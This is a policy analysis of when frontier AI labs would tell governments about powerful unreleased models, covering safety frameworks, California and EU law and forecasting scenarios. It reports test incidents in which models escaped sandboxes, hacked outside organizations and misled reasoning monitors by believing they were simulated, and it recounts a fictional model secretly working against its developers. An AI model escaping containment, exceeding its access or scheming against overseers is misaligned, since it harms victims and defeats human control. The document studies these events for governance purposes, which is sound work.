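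OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, including when it will inform authorities. After a safety incident, OpenAI analyzes whether it has a legal duty to report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". If it has a duty, it will gather the information and meet the deadline. The only firm commitment is therefore to report when the law requires it, and this applies only after an incident. The framework's top tier for loss of control describes a model "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects, which can work alone for long periods. Such a model might well be decisive. OpenAI could not deploy it without adequate safeguards, but the framework does not require anyone to tell a government that the model exists.

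Anthropic made a more useful promise in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026. The company said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more protection than ASL-2, the policy's second level. A capability could trigger this notice even if Anthropic had no plans to release the model. But Anthropic applied the next level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and every stronger model was likely to need it too. A notice at that threshold would not have helped the government tell a decisive model from an ordinary new one.

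The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that reach a critical capability level and pose an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework lists calling law enforcement among several possible steps against imminent threats. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework provides for restricting access to models with dangerous capabilities or stopping their development.

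| Framework | What the lab would do | Trigger | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Report to the authorities | An incident that the law makes reportable | "will" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Notify a US government body | A model that needs more than ASL-2 protection | "will" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Share information with governments | An unmitigated, material risk to public safety | "aim to" |
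| xAI, 2025 | Notify law enforcement | An imminent threat of serious harm | "would", as one potential step |
| Meta, 2025 | Withhold the model or stop work on it | A high or critical risk | No specific promise of notice |

Google DeepMind's word "unmitigated" excludes the most important case, a lab that has a decisive model under good control. That lab could reasonably say it had mitigated the risk, and under this wording it would have nothing to share.

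All five companies can rewrite these documents without outside permission. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the governance framework. A board committee sees the important ones, and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. A lab could therefore remove a promise before explaining why. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite its safety rules after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February 24 and May 26.

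### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The first of those four versions removed Anthropic's best-known commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company had promised since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's staff first got access to Mythos Preview, but there is no evidence that the model prompted the change.

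Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* mainly because of competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. Anthropic (2026) also described the new version as more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. It also sets rules for published risk reports, including when outsiders review them and what Anthropic may redact.

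Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic limited Mythos Preview six weeks later, somewhat to its own disadvantage. But the episode supports Brockman and Sutskever's old worry that people abandon such promises once keeping them requires a sacrifice.

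Anthropic's argument applies to a lab with rivals close behind. A lab with a decisive capability has no competitor pulling ahead, so it would lose this excuse for not pausing. TIME reported that the new policy still promises a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The leaders make both judgments themselves, and if they think the model is safe in the company's hands, the company would not have to delay.

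Competition also gives a lab much less reason to drop a promise to notify the government than to drop a promise to pause. The lab can keep working after it sends an official a confidential letter, whereas it may fall behind its rivals if it pauses.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million (CalMatters, 2025). The state can enforce a lab's framework until the lab changes it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write them narrowly.

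SB 53 also covers models that a lab uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, according to the law as quoted on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. This is probably the closest American law comes to requiring a report on an unreleased model.

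Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it, so that whole period could have fallen between two summaries three months apart. Developers also decide what to assess. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' public disclosures and only required them to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

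A decisive model could also fall outside the definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. If a model obeyed the lab and gave it an overwhelming lead in research, the lab could truthfully report a low risk.

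Separately, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The developer must also report whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text on CounselStack. But an incident counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, if a catastrophic risk becomes real, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

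The information goes first to a California state emergency agency. The state may forward incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027 as the due date for the agency's first annual report to the legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) defends this design as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions, and public bodies then check the results. Ziosi concedes that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement. Both gaps matter here because models that improve themselves would change faster than a quarterly summary could show.

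New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has a similar law. With a shorter deadline, officials learn of an incident sooner, but only after something has gone wrong.

### The European rules and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act has an earlier trigger than any of these. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or after the developer learns that it will. Labs plan large training runs months ahead, so the Commission could in principle hear about a frontier model before it exists. But the notice concerns computing power, and a decisive model might use about as much as its predecessor.

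Much fuller information comes later, under a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the European market, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

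It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's disclosure rules apply to a model that never leaves the lab. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A lab that used a model with decisive capability only to design better AI could claim both exemptions.

On the opposite reading, a company puts an AI system into service when it uses the system itself, so a model that thousands of employees rely on is no longer just an experiment. The Act's preamble partly supports this, because it treats purely internal use as outside the rules only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes the code for a lab's commercial products might fail that test. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*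 sets out several such arguments and the objections to them.

The Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the Union, which weakens the second reading, though that reading is attractive as policy. The American labs do most of their research in California. A lab that kept a decisive model there and used it only for research could reasonably argue that it had no obligations to Brussels. That argument would be weaker if the lab had intended to sell the model when training began. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers also think the exemption covers the summer's test incidents.

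| Duty | What triggers it | Does it depend on release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 public report on a model | Deployment of a new model | Yes |
| SB 53 summary of internal risk | A regular schedule | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act incident reports | A qualifying incident | No |
| EU notice of a large model | Computing power used in training | No, but exemptions may apply |
| EU code's report on a model | Sale or other supply in the EU | Yes |
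| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A planned release | Yes |

None of these triggers is the discovery that a model would give its owner a decisive advantage. The closest proposal came in September, when OpenAI called for requiring safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. If officials received the documentation, they would learn about a model during training, but they would still have to work out the strategic consequences themselves.

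### Employees who might speak first

If executives kept a decisive model secret, an employee might still report it. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general or a federal authority if they have good reason to think the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

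The first people to notice a decisive capability may not be on the safety team. A researcher who trains models, for example, might see the research speedup first but not qualify for this protection. Someone who feared that executives would misuse an obedient model would also have to show that the feared misuse met a definition based on deaths and damage.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose protecting employees who report risks to "public safety or national security" to the appropriate government offices. The words "national security" would cover a decisive model much better. They also propose reporting duties for the labs, and argue that such measures cost companies little while giving officials time to build expertise before they need it. They are right about the cost, but a lab may worry more about what officials would do with the information.

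### A trial of disclosure: the 2026 test incidents

The break-ins of 2026 happened while labs were testing how well their models could hack. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible in its case, so rules that apply only when a model is released would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet from an environment that should have been cut off from it, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of such activity. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems from July 11. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, told users what had happened and said that the company had reported it to law enforcement.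 An alert went off at OpenAI on July 19, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that Hugging Face, the victim, spoke publicly about the breach five days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face also gave more detail at first. It published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26.

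KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but does not say when. OpenAI's August summary of the incident does not mention these communications. The day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also volunteered that it had paused another unreleased model after the model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

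OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which started on July 23, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic told its testing partner and started contacting the affected organizations on July 27, and published its findings on July 30. In August it found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. It disclosed this incident on September 9, after scanning about 481 million more transcripts and finding nothing else as serious.

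| Incident | Happened | Company understood it | Company published | Notice to officials | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | July 21 | Yes, on an unstated date | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| Anthropic, first three | Earliest in April | July 23–24 | July 30 | None mentioned | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September 9 | None mentioned | Anthropic |

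KQED remarked in July that silence from Meta and Google did not prove that nothing had happened there. Both companies later confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

OpenAI published a day after it made the connection, and Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of learning what had happened. Both would have comfortably met SB 53's 15-day deadline, but the law did not apply because nobody was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold.

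The longer delays came before discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the organizations it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. A legal deadline that starts at discovery does little to shorten such delays. A promise to inform the government also does little if the staff who see the first signs do not alert the executives who would decide whether to do so. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

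Early disclosure can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' values, largely because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on Claude's account. An official who read only the first post would have misjudged the danger. Outside investigators such as METR, whom both labs invited, are therefore valuable, though they are not required to report to the government.

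A lab that lets officials test its models gives up some control over when they learn about a problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, so the testers did not have to rely on a lab's disclosure.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's, because nobody was looking for Anthropic's incidents. Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement when OpenAI made its disclosure, and investigators might have traced the attack anyway. Disclosure was easier for Anthropic, though, because OpenAI had received the worst of the publicity nine days earlier and Anthropic could present its own cases as less serious.

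California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). He was suing over the hack itself, and a cover-up would have made OpenAI's position worse. Even so, a lab's lawyers might decide to say as little as possible next time. OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

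All of these disclosures concerned accidents that affected someone outside the company. An outsider might have discovered them, and a company that admitted them could hope for credit. If a lab quietly ran a decisive model in-house, there would be no affected outsider, such as Hugging Face, to report it.

### The argument over keeping the best models inside

Many researchers expect labs to keep their strongest models to themselves as AI gets better at AI research. Computing power is limited, and chips serving customers cannot also run experiments. If a model can do the work of thousands of good researchers, using it to build the next one may be worth more than selling it. Releasing a model also lets competitors train their own models on its answers, and triggers the rules and tests that apply only on release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company using its best models only internally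 could gain enormous power before outsiders noticed.

The incidents confirm that labs run models they do not plan to sell, but are weaker evidence that labs hold back far better models than they release. OpenAI's internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and Anthropic considered its internal research model roughly equal to Mythos 5. Labs also need revenue to pay for their data centers, and a company that holds back a slightly better model may lose its customers before its research produces results. A lab has a strong incentive to hold a model back only when it expects its lead to grow, which is also when the model is most likely to become decisive.

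The security case for secrecy is serious. Foreign intelligence services would learn from an announcement which company to target, and competitors would learn that the result was possible. Szilard wanted to keep fission results from the Germans for similar reasons. A rival state that believed it was about to lose permanently might attack the lab's data centers. On this view, a lab should reveal nothing until it has secured the model, and perhaps nothing after that.

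But this is an argument against telling the public. Szilard went to governments in confidence, and officials can keep secrets too. SB 53 already requires a confidential channel for summaries of internal risk, and Winter and Bullock want governments to build secure ways to collect and share such information. Each additional person who knows increases the chance of a leak, so a lab could reasonably insist on first telling only a few officials with security clearances.

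*America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese spies are already inside the labs. If so, a lab that told nobody about an unreleased model might leave the Chinese government knowing more about it than the US government does.

Secrecy also removes people who might catch a mistake. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the model's surroundings as simulated. A lab that relied entirely on its own staff and models to judge a decisive system could make the same kind of error, with nobody outside able to notice.

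## What labs do in written scenarios and simulation exercises

No lab has yet built a model with decisive capability, so there is no record of how executives behave in the months before one. Forecasters and former lab staff have tried to predict this by writing month-by-month scenarios or having players act out the decisions. They generally expect officials to learn about the leading lab's models early, but they disagree about whether the government would then take control.

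### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner expected the government to act first. In "The Project," chapter IV of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence.

He thought a private company could not keep Chinese intelligence from stealing its models, because that would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for the data centers. A chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might also be able to overthrow the government. Competing labs would struggle to slow down together when they needed time for safety work, and only a state could build alliances and keep hostile countries from using their own systems. He thought regulation would be too slow because leaders would face life-or-death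 decisions on ambiguous evidence while the situation changed every week.

Security is his best argument. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping a determined state from stealing a model may be impossible without government help. But intelligence agencies could help guard a lab that stayed private, and a government project would not automatically be secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a government project built from today's components might have Chinese sabotage deep inside its data centers.

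Aschenbrenner compared the likely turning point to the spring of 2020. Few officials took Covid seriously at first, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. For AI, he thought the shock might be a model that hacked critical systems by itself or helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that superintelligence was near, and the labs would then "voluntarily" merge into the national effort. His quotation marks suggest that he did not expect the labs to have much choice.

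Aschenbrenner did not think this had to mean nationalization. He suggested that the labs might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. Boeing can sell airliners to anyone, even though it can sell stealth fighters only to the government. A lab's investors would probably accept such an arrangement more readily than a seizure. But Aschenbrenner expected civilian uses to flourish only after the most dangerous period had passed, so the lab might lose sales for a long time.

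He treated the project as inevitable, but thought its timing, its foreign partners and above all its competence were not yet settled. He wanted it to start a couple of years before the crisis, so that officials could learn the subject and secure the labs. If he is right, a lab that expects to lose control anyway helps everyone by telling the government early.

By December 2026, one of the shocks he described had arrived, since Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws by itself. Some officials had already adopted his comparison. Semafor (2025) reported that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project". The same month, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two AI industry leaders argued in a policy paper that countries should be wary of racing for superintelligence, just as they do not seek monopolies over nuclear weapons.

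The labs have not merged, and Congress has not funded a national project. The government responded to Mythos and its successors with tests, export controls and limits on releases. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he predicted that officials would be late and clumsy. Still, the events of 2026 count somewhat against him, because officials found that they could restrict a lab's strongest models with a letter, which leaves them with less need for a national project.

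### OpenBrain and the White House in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of a lab's dealings with the state is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, mainly to speed up its own research.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain does | What the government learns or does |
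|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Trains Agent-1, a good hacker that could also help terrorists design bioweapons | Hears from the company that the model will refuse malicious requests |
| January 2027 | Decides not to release Agent-2 | A few dozen officials know what the model can do |
| February 2027 | Presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and government AI testers | The president decides against nationalization and adds security terms to the company's Pentagon contract |
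| May 2027 | Keeps Agent-3 for its own use | The president and his advisers have seen an early version in a briefing |
| July 2027 | Announces AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 | The president's support protects the company from competitors who want it regulated |
| August 2027 | Assures the president that its systems are fully obedient | The White House wiretaps employees and plans for a crisis |
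| October 2027 | Loses control of the story when an employee leaks a memo about Agent-4 | Officials join a committee that oversees the company |

OpenBrain has selfish reasons for the February briefing. Its leaders see the executive branch as practically the only body that can still stop them. They also think officials might find out anyway and resent not having been told. Nobody has threatened the company, so the briefing is voluntary in the sense used here, though its leaders know how much power the government has.

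Officials are mostly interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. When someone raises nationalization, the president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, reply that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Chinese spies then steal the model. OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft, and military and intelligence staff join its security team.

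The company is much less open about whether it can control its models. In September its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. They circulate a memo and urge management to stop using the model until they understand what is going on. The story does not mention anyone telling the government before a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. OpenBrain briefs officials on how powerful its models are, which makes it look valuable, but the worst news about their safety reaches the public through a leak. Real labs did better in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models' break-ins within about a week of understanding them. Those break-ins had outside victims, though, whereas Agent-4 had never left the company.

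America's allies learn even less at first. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the British AI institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so in May the British government still knows nothing about Agent-3. Britain gets limited access only in August, when the White House decides to share some copies with its closest intelligence allies. Many of the real rules that apply only on release also fail to cover models used only inside a lab.

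After the leak, the government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the oversight committee, which includes company managers and several officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. This is one of the less convincing parts of the story. By June most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully to the research, so their protest would hardly slow the work, though it could embarrass the president.

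The story then splits into two endings. In the more hopeful one, the committee votes six to four to slow down. The president persuades the heads of the other American labs to accept a "soft nationalization" in exchange for concessions, including a place in the project. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI work of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the president.

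It is uncertain whether a real president could do this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act would let him control the distribution of computing resources, which could amount to a ban on training frontier models outside a government project. But lawyers might well contest this, especially if neither Congress nor the courts had approved. The ending also gives a leading lab a reason other than safety to give early briefings. OpenBrain gains the president's support before its competitors can ask him to slow it down, and he later gives OpenBrain their chips.

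### How the scenario has held up

In July 2025, Kokotajlo's group, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its median estimate for an AI that could replace the best human coders about a year and a half later. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its medians were somewhat later. By July 2026, Kokotajlo put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with him. These changes affect when the scenario's events happen more than the order in which the company and the government act.

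In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, credits it with predicting "something like the fight over Fable." That is generous, because OpenBrain is on good terms with the president in the scenario, and he tightens his control by changing a contract the company wants to keep. Anthropic was suing the administration, which shut down its two newest models with a letter. OpenBrain also shares Agent-2 with officials but not with other companies, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to dozens of companies, some of them probably before it told the government.

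The scenario was more accurate about what would concern officials. It predicted that a general model's hacking skill would get their attention, and that they would hear about it from the lab. It also predicted that a lab would withhold a dangerous model and describe this as responsible, though Anthropic announced its model publicly and OpenBrain did not.

### Plans A to D

The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, later sorted possible futures partly by how much the state is involved. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, describes four:

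| Plan | The US government's part | The labs' part |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down, with each side checking the other | Work within the agreed limits |
| B | Tries to build a lead of at least a year, without a strong international agreement | Cooperate, or risk sabotage if they refuse |
| C | Limited | One or more fairly careful companies gather computing power, then use their lead for safety work |
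| D | Very limited oversight, if any | Race each other to superintelligence |

Marsh considered C or D the most likely and A the least. He wrote that as of 2025 only a handful of people in the three branches of government understood what was happening, and that much AGI development already took place in secret. He therefore proposed a joint committee of Congress that could subpoena lab leaders, including for confidential information. He probably did not expect the labs to volunteer everything, since the committee would then have less need for subpoenas.

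Marsh's ranking is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's confidence. Both think the government should be involved, but Aschenbrenner expects a crisis to force it to act, while Marsh thinks officials could fail to understand the crisis until it is too late. Officials did act in the summer of 2026, which somewhat weakened Marsh's case. Even so, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, after the Mythos affair, that the world was mostly still on Plan D.

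In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a full version of its favorite plan in *AI 2040*, which calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* also relabels some of the alternatives. Plan B is now a fight with China, Plan C is a lab using its lead to work on safety, and a new Plan S would shut down development altogether.

In Plan A, several "Mythos moments" convince the US government that events are out of control. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president makes a deal with China. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese competitors keep training models, but in data centers that both countries can inspect and below a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

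Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". A lab that was this transparent would have no separate decision to make about telling the government. He has also suggested limits on how labs use their computing power, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. Such a rule would make it much harder for a lab to reach decisive capability in private, because it could not move most of its chips to internal work when a model became good at research.

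The plan depends on unusually wise leaders in Washington, as its supporters admit. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

A reader commenting on the announcement raised the good objection that the plan does not consider a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that candidates competing to sound tough on an unpopular industry might well propose one, and that a president who believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a deal with China would hardly leave it in private hands. *AI 2027*, by the same authors as the plan, describes something close to this, so they know it is possible. Inspection might reduce the need for a takeover, since a government that can see what a lab is training and forbid the next step already has most of the control that ownership would give it, but this argument might not persuade voters.

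### Control by informal pressure

Some people who write about AI alignment expect officials to gain control more quietly. Two officials might visit each leading lab and say that their superiors would just like to follow its progress toward AGI, unofficially, to avoid the commotion that would follow if Congress or the president became involved. The company would have little reason to refuse. The officials could then watch for months or years and take formal control only if AGI seemed close.

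If the company hesitated, officials would have laws to point to. Export rules for technology with military uses are broad, and officials could threaten to apply them before anyone had formally classified a model as a weapon. An executive might pretend to cooperate while hiding the lab's best results, or fight in court. Neither is likely to work for long against a government with jurisdiction over the lab's leaders and staff, unless the AI improves so quickly that officials run out of time.

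If this is right, a lab's choice matters less than when someone in the security agencies starts to take AGI seriously. The example also blurs the line between a voluntary briefing and a compulsory one, because the officials never make a threat but the executives know what could happen if they refuse.

The events of June 2026 partly confirmed the argument, since officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and used export controls when it refused. But the refusal suggests that an informal request may not be enough. Officials had also learned of the problem from Amazon. Quiet monitoring depends on honest answers from the lab, and two visitors without technical staff could easily miss a model that the lab did not mention.

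### What tabletop exercises can show

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as the president or the head of a lab, the organizers describe what is happening, and the players decide what to do. The authors wrote that running the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI, and that they understood the strategic situation better as a result.

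The scenario includes no count of how often the player in charge of the company told the government, or of what that player offered. OpenBrain's February briefing may reflect what most players did, or only what the authors found plausible afterward. The games are a reason to take the story seriously, but they are not 25 separate pieces of evidence about how labs behave. Even with a count, 25 games would be a small sample, especially if some people played more than once.

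Players also have much less at stake than executives. A player can hand a model to the president and lose nothing, whereas a real chief executive would be risking the company, so players might be too willing to share. But players can also lie to the government without fear of prison, so the games could instead understate how willing labs would be to share.

The rules of an exercise also affect its outcome. If the organizers decide that intelligence agencies are likely to discover a secret model, a sensible player will report it first. The game then mainly shows what follows from the organizers' assumption. A written scenario also mainly shows what follows from its assumptions. More than 100 people, including dozens of experts, gave feedback on *AI 2027* or otherwise contributed to it. Their input probably removed some mistakes, but it would not have removed assumptions that most of those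 experts shared.

The most useful participants in these exercises would be people who run labs, and the Pentagon has arranged something similar. Its contracts with AI companies, reported by The Intercept, provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of their own future products. The stated aim is to help the military avoid "strategic surprise". The exercises give labs a regular occasion to warn officials about models not yet on sale.

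Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the contracts' claims about the labs' forecasting skill were dubious. A lab can also fulfill its contract by describing the next generation of AI in general terms, without revealing that it already has a particular model running. A company that the Pentagon has blacklisted, as it did Anthropic, would presumably not be at the exercise.

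### Where the forecasts agree

None of these writers puts a percentage on nationalization. Aschenbrenner is nearly certain there will be a government project, though he thinks the companies might stay nominally private. Marsh expects the government to play a small part. Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, reports that experts disagree about how likely a centralized project is, and takes no position. The 5% to 20% estimate for Plan A doesn't apply to nationalization, because that plan leaves the labs in private hands.

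These accounts agree more about the order of events. Officials get real control only after a shock such as a theft, a leak or a frightening demonstration, not after a briefing alone. In *AI 2027*, the company offers the government briefings without being asked, accepts security staff after a theft, and shares management after a scandal. No leading lab in these accounts offers the government a veto before officials ask for one.

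This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI and Kokotajlo's group produced or published most of the later work. The Mythos affair provides more independent support. Anthropic chose to brief officials, but let them influence who got the model only after they objected.

The delay between a lab's first briefing and government control may matter most. In *AI 2027* it lasts eight months, from February to October. When the company first briefs officials, its AI has made its research on algorithms roughly three times as fast, and by the time officials join the oversight committee, about 50 times as fast. In Anthropic's case, less than three months passed between the first dated report of a warning about Mythos Preview and the order that shut down its successors. A real government might therefore act faster than the one in the story,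 but in those three months a lab whose research was moving at 50 times its old speed would make about as much progress on algorithms as it would have made in a decade at the old pace.

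## The cases compared: what a lab gains and loses by telling

Forecasters mostly expect labs to offer the government information before they offer it control, and the labs behaved that way in 2026. Some earlier inventors, such as the Wright brothers and Leo Szilard, offered governments more than information.

| Case | Who moved first | Level of involvement | What the private party needed from the state | What the state did next |
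|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers, 1905 | The inventors | Offered a sale or a transfer | A buyer | Turned them down, then bought one airplane in 1908 |
| Fission physicists, 1934–1940 | The scientists | Briefings, and transfer of one patent | Secrecy, official backing and a little money | Hesitated, then took over the work |
| OpenAI's founders, 2017 | OpenAI | Briefings about an alleged Chinese project | Billions of dollars | Doubted the claim |
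| Pentagon dispute, 2025–2026 | The Pentagon, by demanding new terms | Sale of finished models | A customer | Blacklisted Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Anthropic | Notice, briefings and testing | Help organizing defenders, and better relations | Objected to wider access |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Notice and testing | No objection to the release | Forced the model offline |
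| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI | Briefings and testing, then a say over customers | Permission for a wide release | Approved each early customer |
| Test break-ins, summer 2026 | The labs, though Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI | Notice after the event | Credit for owning up | California sued OpenAI |

In every case except the Pentagon dispute, the private party spoke up before officials demanded anything. The list probably makes companies look more open than they are, because a lab that successfully hid a strong model would not be on it.

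The parties with the least to lose offered the most. Szilard gave up an idea that nobody wanted to fund, whereas a frontier lab would give up one of the world's most valuable companies. Officials also react much faster now. The Wrights waited three years for a contract, but Anthropic lost Fable 5 three days after releasing it.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a lab's leaders consider five things:

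- **B** is the value of the help they would get from the state if they told it about the model.
- **q** is the chance that officials would find out anyway.
- **D** is the cost to the lab of being found out.
- **p** is the chance that telling would cost the lab control of the model.
- **L** is how much the leaders would lose along with that control.

The lab can expect B − pL if it tells and −qD if it stays silent, so it does better by telling if B + qD is greater than pL.

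If B is 20, q is 0.5, D is 60 and L is 100, the left side is 20 + 30 = 50 for any value of p.

| Chance that telling costs control (p) | B + qD | pL | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
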